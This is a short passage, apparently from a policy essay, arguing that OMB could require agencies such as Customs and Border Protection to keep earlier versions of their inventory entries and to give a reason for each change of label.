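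Selbst's argument therefore requires that organisations cannot improve their record by removing things from it, a condition his critics would probably also accept. OMB could require agencies to keep every earlier version of an inventory entry and to give a reason for each change of label. This would cost very little, and travellers could still read in the current inventory how Customs and Border Protection had once planned to protect them.
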